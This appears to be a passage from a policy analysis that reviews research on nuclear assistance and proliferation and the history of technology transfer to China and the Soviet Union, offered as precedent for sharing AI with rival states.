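Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help. He counted a country as receiving *sensitive* assistance if a more advanced state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Reactors, scientific exchanges and help with uranium mining did not count.

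He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. He then used data on 156 countries to estimate how sensitive help changed the yearly risk of acquiring a weapon, adjusting for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. The estimated coefficient was 2.093, so recipients had about 8.1 times the risk of otherwise similar countries (*e*^2.093 ≈ 8.1), an increase of 711%.

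Some of that difference could arise because countries that want weapons look harder for sensitive help. Kroenig therefore repeated the analysis on the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, and recipients' risk was still 338% higher. When he matched recipients with non-recipients of similar wealth, industry and security, the estimate rose to about thirteen times the risk of non-recipients.

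These numbers rest on very few events. Only three of the twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired weapons by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. Kroenig's result remained statistically significant when he dropped any one of the three, but not when he dropped any two. A figure such as 711% therefore suggests a large effect but not its exact size.

The three cases are also weak evidence about civil trade with no military purpose. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reprocessing plant, and China gave Pakistan a design and highly enriched uranium. The suppliers had strategic reasons to want a stronger recipient, and often helped for little or no money. Japan, by contrast, received French reprocessing technology for its power programme in the 1970s and has still not built a bomb.

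Even so, it is easy to see why sensitive help would matter. Kroenig lists working designs, lower costs, less time exposed to foreign pressure, and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that engineers learn on the job and find hard to write down. For example, the cylinders in an enrichment centrifuge spin at about the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

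Alexander Montgomery is more sceptical about what foreign help achieves. In 2005 he argued that recipients without tacit knowledge would still struggle to build weapons, and in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) he argued that assistance can even impede a nuclear programme. Libya fits the first argument well. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. A government that buys a kit may also put off training its own engineers, and then have nobody who can fix it when it fails. Kroenig's average does not rule this out, since most of the recipients he studied never built a weapon.

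Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides experts, equipment and training for purposes ranging from cancer treatment to uranium mining. They found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, had a higher risk of weapons programmes. This finding is awkward for the IAEA because it also inspects for misuse, but it does not show that a radiotherapy project carries a similar risk.

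### Power reactors

Miller tested whether countries with nuclear energy programmes were more likely to begin seeking nuclear weapons, which is closer to the question governments face when a country wants to buy a nuclear power station. He compared countries with and without programmes in each year from 1954 to 2000, and recorded whether they began seeking weapons the year after. The result depends on whether a reactor under construction counts as a programme.

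| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly rate of starting to seek weapons, with a programme | Yearly rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (592 country-years) | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (780 country-years) | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) |

Countries with energy programmes were slightly less likely to seek weapons under the stricter definition, but more than twice as likely under the broader one. The latter difference came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.10).

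Multiplying out the percentages gives only about 15 new weapons programmes in all. One began in a country with an operating reactor, or four in countries with energy programmes on the broader definition. Iran is one of the doubtful cases, because its weapons programme began during the war with Iraq, when work on its power station had stopped. When Miller left Iran out of a simple model based on the broader definition, the link between energy and weapons programmes was no longer close to statistically significant.

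The broader definition still seems the fairer test of whether civil nuclear technology leads to weapons. Training and foreign contracts begin years before a reactor produces electricity, and the stricter definition puts a country with a half-built reactor in the same group as a country with no nuclear industry.

But the raw rates are also a poor guide to cause, because rich industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs. Once Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity, countries with an energy programme on the broader definition had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Across his nine models, which used different definitions and adjustments, seven of the estimates for energy programmes were negative and none was significant.

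Power programmes could still raise the risk of weapons. Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes start so rarely that any effect is hard to detect, and a 40% increase, if real, would matter. For a country with a yearly risk of 0.2%, it would raise the chance of starting a weapons programme over thirty years from about 5.8% to about 8.1%. But the data make it unlikely that the effect is as large as Gilinsky's warning implies.

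*Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Miller, 2017) reports that only five countries had nuclear energy programmes before they sought weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. About ten other countries that sought weapons either worked largely in secret or began building power stations after deciding to seek a bomb. Another 28 countries had energy programmes at some point up to 2009 and never sought a weapon.

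Success rates are also similar. Of nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme, four got them (44%), compared with three of eight without one (37.5%). Foreign contractors briefly worked on a power station in North Korea, and if that counts as an energy programme, the rates become 50% and about 29%. With other researchers' lists of weapons programmes, the gap mostly shrinks or reverses.

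### How a power programme can restrain its owner

Miller thinks civil reactors make bombs technically easier to build but also create political obstacles that roughly cancel the advantage. One obstacle is that other governments have more chances to notice military work, because a power programme has visible buildings, known staff, foreign suppliers and, usually, inspectors.

He tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of assessments where the country also had an energy programme, and in 51.5% where it did not. But they overestimated it in 48.1% of assessments where the country had an energy programme, against 15.2% where it did not, so they were not much more accurate overall. A supplier that wants early warning may accept more false alarms, but these also do harm, especially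 if they lead to sanctions or an attack on a country that is further from a bomb than it seems. The sample may also be skewed, because governments do not declassify mistaken assessments at random.

Without a civil nuclear programme to watch, a weapons programme can stay hidden, as Iraq's did. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that the country's chances of building a bomb depended on obtaining a large foreign reactor. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment instead, and by 1991 it was probably only a few years from a basic weapon.

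Nuclear power can also make a country dependent on foreign fuel. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which few countries produce, so a government that seeks a bomb may lose the fuel for its power stations. Countries that were seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they had an energy programme, compared with 8.9% of the years in which they had none.

Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building a weapon, since the reactors would produce plutonium as well as electricity. But its power reactors came to need American heavy water, which Sweden had received for peaceful use. By 1963 Swedish officials had also worked out that it would be cheaper to run reactors on American enriched fuel, which came with American inspections. The United States kept the fuel's price low partly to steer countries towards such reactors.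 Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but its energy programme had also made one harder to build.

Taiwan already had a weapons programme when it began building nuclear power stations in the 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials said that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The threat to cut off nuclear supplies also helped stop South Korea's weapons programme. All of these governments were friendly to the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea relied on it for protection, so fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller describes them as easy cases for his argument.

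France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important. The restraint therefore depends on a supplier willing to threaten and impose sanctions. It may also be weaker now than in the period Miller studied. In 2017 about 60 reactors were under construction, and American companies had won the export sales for only four of them. Russia had become the dominant exporter.

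### Why the results can all be true

| Study | What counts as help | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil nuclear agreements of all kinds | Seeking and acquiring weapons | Higher risk of both |
| Kroenig | Enrichment, reprocessing, weapons material and bomb designs | Acquiring weapons | About eight times the yearly risk |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA help with the fuel cycle | Seeking weapons | Higher risk |
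| Miller | Power reactors | Seeking and acquiring weapons | No significant difference |

A country can sign many nuclear cooperation agreements without building a power station, and can build power stations without receiving an enrichment plant. Fuhrmann could therefore be right that nuclear cooperation in general raises the risk of proliferation, and Miller could also be right that power programmes, which attract the most scrutiny and have the most to lose from sanctions, do not raise it.

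Fuhrmann may also overestimate the effect of help, because states that want weapons seek help. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 countries in which help has no effect. Half the governments that want a bomb start a weapons programme whether or not they receive help, and no other government does.

| Invented example | Countries | Start a weapons programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb, receive help | 16 | 8 | 50% |
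| Want a bomb, receive no help | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Do not want a bomb, receive help | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Do not want a bomb, receive no help | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| **All that receive help** | **40** | **8** | **20%** |
| **All that receive no help** | **60** | **2** | **3.3%** |

A researcher who sees only the last two rows will find that recipients are six times as likely as non-recipients to start a weapons programme. The first two rows would show why this is misleading, but researchers don't have that information because no dataset records what a government secretly wants. They instead adjust for things that make a bomb attractive, such as a hostile neighbour, and hope that these capture most of the difference. It is also not enough to check that the help came before the weapons programme, because a government may want a weapon for years before its cabinet makes the decision that a dataset records.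 Sweden, for example, was already interested in a bomb when it got its reactors, but had not yet decided to build one.

Selection could also make power programmes look safer than they are, if suppliers refused reactors to the buyers they most suspected of wanting weapons. Miller found little sign of this. Libya and Iran had both already started weapons programmes when other governments tried to stop them from building power reactors, and those governments succeeded only with Libya.

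### The critics and later work

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same journal as his article, and he replied. Kroenig had already reported a result that was hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. In a footnote to his 2009 paper, he wrote that countries that had received foreign help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, and that this result was statistically significant in some of his models. He suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working.

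In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) develops that idea with case studies of how governments decided whether to join the treaty and related agreements. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined, and she found that offering nuclear technology was effective in persuading governments to join. Membership then made any later attempt at a bomb harder. A comparison of countries that did and did not receive help can easily miss this benefit, because a government may join in the hope of a reactor that it never buys. Some members would have joined anyway, though, so the treaty does not fully explain the low rate of weapons programmes among them.

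Nuclear help may also benefit the donor by providing information. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which help brings a recipient closer to a bomb but also lets the donor see how capable the recipient's scientists are. The donor can then better judge what else to offer in return for restraint, and may find that knowledge worth the risk. In the model, help sometimes leads to a weapon that the recipient would not otherwise have built. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often these outcomes have occurred.

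### The kind of help and the checks on it

The case against sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology is the strongest, even though Kroenig's numbers are small, because these plants directly produce the material that a bomb needs. For reactors and training, the average effect is uncertain and could be close to zero. Whether a recipient accepts inspections, and whether it depends on a supplier that would cut it off, seem to be better guides to the danger than whether it received help at all. This is a judgement from several kinds of evidence, because none of the four studies compares the same technology with and without inspections.

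Sorting technologies into sensitive and safe is also not enough. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from its Cirus reactor rather than from Tarapur, which had inspectors and needed imported fuel. Yet Kroenig's definition of sensitive help excludes Cirus because it was a reactor, and Miller's definition of an energy programme excludes it because it produced no electricity.

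## What happened when China and the Soviet Union received technology

Taiwan and South Korea gave up their nuclear weapons programmes partly because the United States could cut off their reactor fuel and military protection. No supplier had such leverage over China or the Soviet Union, which had very large armies and intended to defend themselves. China received a great deal of technology from the Soviet Union in the 1950s and from the West after 1972, and the Soviet Union bought a great deal from the West in the 1970s. These are the closest precedents for sharing AI with a rival power, and they test whether sharing can turn a state into a partner when the giver neither occupies nor protects it.

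### Soviet aid to Chinese industry

China was an ally of the Soviet Union, not a former enemy, when the help began. The two countries signed an alliance treaty in February 1950, a few months after the Communists took power in Beijing. Over the next seven years they agreed on what became known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. Most were power stations, coal mines, steelworks and machinery plants copied from Soviet ones. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) puts their total value at about $80 billion in 2020 dollars, or 45.7% of China's GDP in 1949. Unlike Marshall aid, which was mostly grants, none of this was free. The Soviet Union lent China $300 million, a tenth of what China had asked for, and charged world prices for the machinery.

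Soviet experts were supposed to spend about three years at each plant. They taught engineers mathematics, physics and planning, showed supervisors how to check quality and reduce scrap, and trained technicians on the new machines. Some of what they taught had come from the United States. Soviet planners had adopted American "scientific management" in the early 1930s, and *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* describes how the Soviet Union recruited more than 5,000 North American specialists in the same period for the wood industry around Karelia. American methods had reached communist China within about thirty years through the Soviet Union, then America's main enemy.

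Soviet deliveries to China ran late because factories could not keep up with the orders, fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Many plants were still waiting when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in July 1960. Giorcelli and Li used these delays to estimate the effect of this help, following 304 steel plants from 1949 to 2000. Of these, 98 had received both Soviet machines and training, 91 only the machines, and 115 neither, so that last group kept its old Chinese equipment. They treated the difference in what each group received as largely accidental because the three groups had similar output, workforces and locations beforehand.

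Seven years after delivery, plants that received only machines produced 12.0% more steel than plants that received nothing, but this advantage had disappeared after twenty years. Training had a more lasting effect. Plants that received it produced 19.1% more than the machines-only plants after twenty years and 48.7% more after forty. They also developed new steelmaking processes in the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign companies, and exported more high-quality steel once the country opened up.

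These percentages need the same caution as the Italian ones, because Giorcelli also wrote the retracted study of Italian companies, which likewise concluded that the benefits of training last longer than those of machinery. The retraction does not cover the Chinese study, which has a second author and different data. But outsiders cannot easily check the plant records, which come from restricted archives. It would be unwise to use the Chinese study in place of the Italian one until someone else has examined its data.

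Other work on the projects' long-term effects is more mixed. A 2022 study by Heblich and colleagues, which Giorcelli and Li discuss, found that counties with one of the projects ended up producing less than similar counties without one because they had specialised too narrowly. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) credits the projects with producing many engineers, managers and skilled workers before China's market reforms. This claim is plausible and does not depend on the exact figures for steel.

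### Nuclear help and the break with Moscow

Soviet nuclear help to China began as civil aid. Shen and Xia (2012) reconstructed its history from Chinese and Russian archives in *Between Aid and Restriction*. In 1954 Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China with peaceful atomic energy because he was competing to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao Zedong's support. Soviet specialists built a research reactor near Beijing and trained Chinese physicists, but Mao intended from the start to use the help to develop a nuclear weapon.

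In June 1957 Khrushchev survived an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and Mao quickly took his side. That October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry. It promised equipment for enriching uranium, missiles to copy, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia believe Khrushchev was returning a political favor. The timing supports this view, since Moscow had put off Chinese requests for help with weapons until then.

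Even at its most generous, the Soviet Union limited what it shared with China. Its weapons scientists could describe only a bomb design from 1951, and the R-2 missiles it sent were a type its own forces had already retired. Some specialists were so unsure of what they were allowed to say that they repeated what was already in the newspapers.

The relationship went wrong in the summer of 1958. China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev then had to offer China nuclear protection. When an American Sidewinder missile landed unexploded in China, the Chinese delayed handing it over to the Soviets for study, and it arrived without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev decided not to send the model bomb. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for it and then complained about the storeroom's security, while the model apparently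 sat in sealed railway cars in the Soviet Union. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that delivery would have to wait about two years to avoid upsetting talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left, and only nine of the thirty nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to help build were complete.

China tested a bomb anyway on October 16, 1964. It had named the project "596", after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. Historians disagree about how much the earlier help mattered. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested in 1964 without it. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects Soviet claims to have saved China at least fifteen years, and argues that Moscow often delivered less than it had promised. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Soviet Union trained the people and laid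 out the industry but kept back some of the hardest technology, including the barriers used to enrich uranium, which the Chinese had to work out for themselves.

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to send the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. That year the report to the Chinese party congress urged the country to prepare for nuclear war with both superpowers, according to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026).

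The aid helped secure China's cooperation with the Soviet Union for most of a decade, and Mao supported Khrushchev when Khrushchev needed it. But the stake China had gained in the relationship did not outweigh the two governments' quarrels over ideology, Taiwan and how to deal with the United States.

The Soviet guarantee China held under the 1950 treaty is also awkward for the security-settlement view, but China did not depend on that guarantee. The last Soviet troops left the naval base at Port Arthur in 1955. In 1958 Moscow proposed a joint submarine fleet and a jointly run naval radio station in China, and Mao angrily rejected both as attempts to control the Chinese coast. A Japanese or West German government of the time could hardly have given the United States that answer. The episode suggests that a written guarantee does little to bind a large state that is unwilling to rely on it.

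### What the West sold to the Soviet Union

In 1969 the United States began loosening its near-embargo on trade with the Soviet bloc. President Nixon hoped trade would give Moscow a reason to show restraint, which is the partnership argument applied to an armed rival.

The most prominent project was a truck plant on the Kama River, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow, which became the largest in the world. The Soviet Union managed the construction itself but bought nearly $1.3 billion worth of Western equipment, know-how and engineering help, including about $500 million from American companies. The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985) estimated that these purchases got the plant running at least five years sooner. The plant made about 600,000 heavy trucks between 1976 and May 1985.

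The Soviet armed forces took 45,000 to 65,000 of the trucks by the end of 1984, about a tenth of production to that point. The CIA expected the share to reach 20% to 30% once the plant was at full capacity, about the same share the military took of all Soviet trucks. So the plant strengthened the Soviet army, mostly by letting it move more supplies with the same number of drivers. The army got these trucks because it drew on the whole truck industry, so inspectors looking for a secret diversion would have found nothing unusual.

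The plant also used its Western equipment badly. Workers damaged or stole parts from 86 automatic riveting machines that had cost about $3.2 million, and most of the machines stopped working within two years. Fire-protection systems for the computer rooms sat outdoors for months until water ruined most of their electrical parts. The Soviet Union had bought some of the best production lines in the world, but the plant had high worker turnover and its managers struggled to get spare parts.

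After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the crisis in Poland that followed, the United States stopped shipments to the plant. This caused delays, but Soviet buyers found most of what they needed in Western Europe and Japan. Fiat, for example, sold them a complete engine assembly line.

A smaller sale caused more alarm. In 1972 the United States approved exports of the Centalign-B, a machine that grinds the tiny, very accurate ball bearings used in missile guidance, after blocking a similar sale in 1961. The Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of the machines, according to Phyllis Schlafly's *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a polemic by a conservative campaigner. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the Pentagon's research agency, thought this one purchase might have removed a bottleneck in an otherwise mature Soviet technology. Soviet missiles did become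 much more accurate in the 1970s, but it is still uncertain how much the grinders contributed.

Trade did not turn the Soviet Union into a partner, though Nixon's idea that it could was never fully tested. In 1974 Congress tied normal trade terms to Jewish emigration, and Moscow withdrew from its trade agreement with the United States. In 1979 American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union were only $183 million, about a tenth of what the Soviet Union spent on advanced machinery from West Germany, France and Japan. Moscow therefore had little American trade to lose when it sent troops into Afghanistan.

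### CoCom and the Bucy report

In 1949 the Western allies founded CoCom, the committee whose rules Toshiba Machine later broke. Its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods that companies could not sell to communist countries without approval. Because CoCom rested on an informal agreement, each government enforced the lists under its own law, and some had legal power to control goods but not technical data. Members could ask for exceptions, and they did so more often in the 1970s because they saw less danger from the East and more opportunity for trade with it.

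In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued that these controls were aimed at the wrong things. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The panel mainly argued that the know-how to design and manufacture a product matters far more than the product. A country that buys a jet engine can power one aircraft, but if its engineers learn to design and build the engine, it can make thousands and may later make a better one. The report called the release of know-how "an irreversible decision", a phrase that American auditors later quoted when discussing Japan's aircraft industry.

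The panel ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology by how much know-how they pass on. Those that require the seller to teach came first: factories that a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, licences with extensive training, and joint ventures. Trade exhibitions, sales brochures and the sale of finished goods without detailed manuals came last. The panel thought buyers could rarely learn how to make a product by taking it apart. It therefore wanted tight control of teaching and quick approval for most product sales, with an exception for "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line the buyer could not otherwise run. It also didn't want to rely on a buyer's promise to use know-how only for civilian purposes.

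The ranking was based on the judgement of specialists in four industries, and the panel itself called it arbitrary. Many of those specialists worked for companies that would have gained from easier product sales, but later evidence supports much of what they said. A National Academies panel agreed in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) that copying was usually unproductive for goods such as advanced chips. It noted that American companies needed considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with access to every detail of the process. It also gave the ball-bearing grinders as an example of keystone equipment.

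Gustafson objected that teaching has lasting effects only if the recipient can absorb the technology, spread it to other factories and build on it. Central planning made Soviet civilian industry bad at all three, and these failings held it back more than any Western embargo could have. But Soviet engineers were already skilled in military fields, where they could learn a great deal from a foreign example. On this account, the same know-how is more dangerous when the recipient is already nearly as advanced as the giver.

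Controlling know-how also proved difficult. A 1979 law required the Pentagon to list the critical technologies, and its first attempt was so broad that, in Gustafson's view, the whole Commerce Department could not have administered it. Spies could get around the controls too. According to papers that a KGB officer passed to France in 1981, Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 requests for Western documents and equipment between 1976 and 1980, and about 70% of the items were under export control. Yet the National Academies panel judged that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. The panel thought that reliance on copied and outdated Western designs might have widened the gap.

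CoCom closed in 1994, according to The Insider. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, members cannot veto one another's sales.

### American engagement with China

American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the United States then banned almost all trade with China until 1971. Fear of the Soviet Union brought the two governments together. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and on January 31, 1979, President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology. Government agencies then ran joint research under the agreement in fields such as physics, farming, health and earthquakes. The two governments kept renewing it for decades, and in December 2024 they extended a narrower version that covers only basic research. Chinese students also began to arrive, and about 370,000 were at American universities by the 2019–20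 academic year.

In the 1980s the help extended to weapons. The United States had lost its listening posts near Soviet missile ranges in the Iranian revolution, and China let American intelligence equip replacements in Xinjiang. The Reagan administration agreed to sell China artillery radars, torpedoes and machinery for making ammunition. The biggest deal, worth about $550 million, was to put American radar and electronics into 55 Chinese fighters. The United States suspended arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and China cancelled the fighter project the following year. It then bought more advanced fighters from Russia, so American weapons contributed little to today's Chinese forces.

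Civilian trade and investment made a much bigger difference. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and its goods exports rose from about $270 billion that year to $2.5 trillion in 2018. In the mid-2000s, foreign-owned companies and joint ventures produced more than half of these exports.

China often asked for know-how in return for access to its market. Foreign car companies could assemble vehicles there only through joint ventures, one of the methods at the top of the Bucy panel's list. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) says that China demanded technology explicitly until it joined the WTO, whose terms forbade such demands, and implicitly afterwards. The transfers typically took years, and some foreign companies held back their best work. The paper's model suggests that others shared more because they expected a long and profitable partnership, which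 gave them a reason to keep teaching and their local partners a reason to keep them satisfied. Volkswagen's venture with the Shanghai carmaker SAIC fits that description.

American companies complained about the pressure but mostly stayed, because the market was too large to leave. In 2018 the Trump administration cited forced technology transfer when it put tariffs on Chinese goods. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the US government has revised those rules several times since.

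China's economy grew by more than 9% a year on average between 1978 and 2018. The table compares China's GDP and military spending with those of the United States, in current dollars. The GDP figures come from the World Bank, and the military spending estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Year | Chinese GDP as a share of American GDP | Chinese military spending | American military spending |
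|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | $22 billion | $320 billion |
| 2010 | 40% | $105 billion | $738 billion |
| 2024 | 64% | $314 billion | $997 billion |

China's military budget stayed close to 2% of GDP throughout, so it grew because the economy did. Dollar figures also understate what the budget buys, since Chinese soldiers and shipyards cost less. By 2024 China had the world's largest navy by number of ships and, according to the Pentagon, more than 600 nuclear warheads.

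### Whether engagement paid for a rival

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021) that engagement was a historic blunder. He reasoned that any state that becomes rich enough will try to dominate its region, so helping China grow was bound to create a rival. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who later worked on China policy in the Biden administration, made a more limited criticism in *The China Reckoning* (2018). They wrote that American governments had expected trade and diplomacy to open up China's politics and make it accept the American-led order, and that neither had happened. Asia Times partly blames the end of CoCom, which it says gave China access to the Western technology behind its rapid expansion.

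Defenders of engagement reply that critics have judged it against goals it never had. In *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019), Alastair Iain Johnston argued that few American officials had promised a democratic China, and that China had come to accept many international rules. The United States and China have not fought since 1953. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people escaped extreme poverty, and Americans got cheaper goods and a large export market. However, one group of economists estimated that Chinese competition cost the United States 2 million to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

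China also became more careful about spreading nuclear technology. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 and promised in 1997 not to start any new nuclear projects with Iran. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros gave American diplomacy much of the credit. That diplomacy combined sanctions with offers of trade and civil nuclear technology, so it is hard to attribute the change to sharing alone. The change also came late, since China was helping Pakistan enrich uranium in the early 1980s, when American engagement was already under way.

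The defenders also argue that China would have grown anyway. Its boom began on farms, where families gained the right to sell what they grew beyond a quota. This change needed no American technology, and the economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated that it accounted for about half the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984. China also had the engineers and managers from the Soviet projects. Much of its foreign investment came from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan, and if the United States had refused to trade, more business might have gone to them and to Europe.

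Even if China would have become a great power without American engagement, engagement could have made it much stronger. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the effect, but suppose, for illustration, that China would have grown by 7% a year for forty years without engagement and by 9% with it. Its economy would have become 15 times larger without engagement and 31 times larger with it. At the same share of GDP, its military budget without engagement would now be about half what it is. In that case, defenders of engagement would be right that the United States could not have prevented China's rise, and critics would also be right that engagement had paid for a large part of China's forces.

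Researchers could get better evidence on growth by comparing Chinese industries that depended on American know-how with industries that got theirs elsewhere or did without, then adding up the results for the whole economy. A synthetic China, built by combining data from other countries as researchers did for Japan to study the alliance, would work badly because no combination of countries resembles China. Researchers could also study particular weapons and trace how many depend on American training or components and how many on Russian designs, espionage or Chinese research.

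The claim that engagement kept the peace needs a different kind of evidence. For example, Chinese records of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which are closed, might show whether leaders held back for fear of losing trade or because the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups. The loosening of economic ties since 2018 is a partial test. If trade was restraining China, its behaviour should become riskier as it has less trade to lose. However, China has also become stronger since then, and Mearsheimer would expect that alone to make its behaviour riskier.

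### Recipients with and without a protector

The table sets these three cases beside three earlier ones.

| Giver and recipient | Who defended the recipient | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States to West Germany, from 1948 | The occupying powers, then NATO | Lasting partner |
| United States to Japan, from the late 1940s | American forces based in Japan | Lasting partner and commercial rival |
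| United States to India, 1950s to 1974 | India itself | Nuclear test, but no hostility to the United States |
| Soviet Union to China, 1950 to 1960 | Mainly China itself, with a Soviet treaty | Nuclear test, then border fighting |
| Western countries to the Soviet Union, 1970s | The Soviet Union itself | Remained a military rival |
| United States to China, from the 1970s | China itself | Partner against Moscow, later a commercial and military rival |

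Both recipients under American protection became very rich, but neither became a military threat to the United States. None of the four transfers to states that defended themselves produced a lasting ally, and three ended with the giver facing a hostile or rival military power. This fits the security-settlement view better than either of the others. The partnership view also has some support, since the United States and China cooperated against the Soviet Union for well over a decade. That cooperation weakened once the Soviet threat had gone, which suggests that the shared enemy had done more than the technology to sustain it.

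Six cases cannot support much more than that, and they differ in several ways at once. China, India and the Soviet Union had far larger populations than Japan or West Germany, and very large states are more able to threaten others and less likely to accept foreign garrisons. The protected recipients were democracies, while China and the Soviet Union were one-party states. The Soviet Union was already a military rival when it bought its truck plant, so the sale cannot have made it one.

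India is the most useful case for separating these explanations, because it was a very large democracy that provided its own defence. It built a nuclear bomb but never became an enemy of the United States, so being large and without a foreign protector does not by itself make a recipient hostile. There is no opposite case to compare, because no country of China's size has ever accepted a rival's troops and protection without first losing a war.

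## Can the giver limit what it shares and enforce the terms?

A government that shares technology with a state it neither occupies nor protects has to rely on the terms of the deal. It can demand something in return, such as an end to a weapons programme, and stop deliveries if the recipient cheats. It can also try to share only technology that would do little harm in hostile hands. The United States has tried both, with North Korea, India, the Soviet Union and Russia, and some of these arrangements lasted much longer than others.

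### Why either side may break a deal

Two governments have a *commitment problem* when both would gain from a deal but at least one expects the other to break it later. The recipient may accept a reactor or a yearly payment and then build a bomb anyway. Or the giver may stop paying once the recipient has dismantled its programme and has nothing left to bargain with. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) argues that a state that expects to lose the ability to build weapons may build them while it still can, because it fears that its rival will otherwise stop making concessions once that ability is gone.

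Spaniel thinks that paying a state not to build a weapon can often work. In the model in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), a rival stops paying if the state starts building, so the state has a reason to keep its promise. Both sides avoid the cost of a weapons programme and can split what they save.

A much simpler bargain than Spaniel's, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Two states divide 1 unit a year of something they both want, and each values next year at 0.9 of this year. The giver starts with all of it. Building a weapon costs the recipient 1 and brings it nothing in the first year, but from the second year it is strong enough to take 0.5 a year. For the recipient, building is worth

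−1 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = −1 + 4.5 = 3.5

A steady payment of x a year is worth 10x, and 0.35 a year is worth as much to the recipient as building the weapon. If the recipient builds it, the giver keeps 1 in the first year and 0.5 a year afterwards, which is worth 5.5 in total. If the giver pays x a year instead, it keeps 10(1 − x), which is more than 5.5 when x is below 0.45. Both sides are therefore better off with a payment between 0.35 and 0.45. The gap of 0.1 a year is worth 1 in total, which is what the weapon would have cost.

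The giver has to pay in instalments, because a recipient that got everything at the start could keep the money and build anyway. The deal also needs some form of inspection. If the recipient could collect one year's payment while building in secret, it would need about 0.39 a year to keep to the deal.

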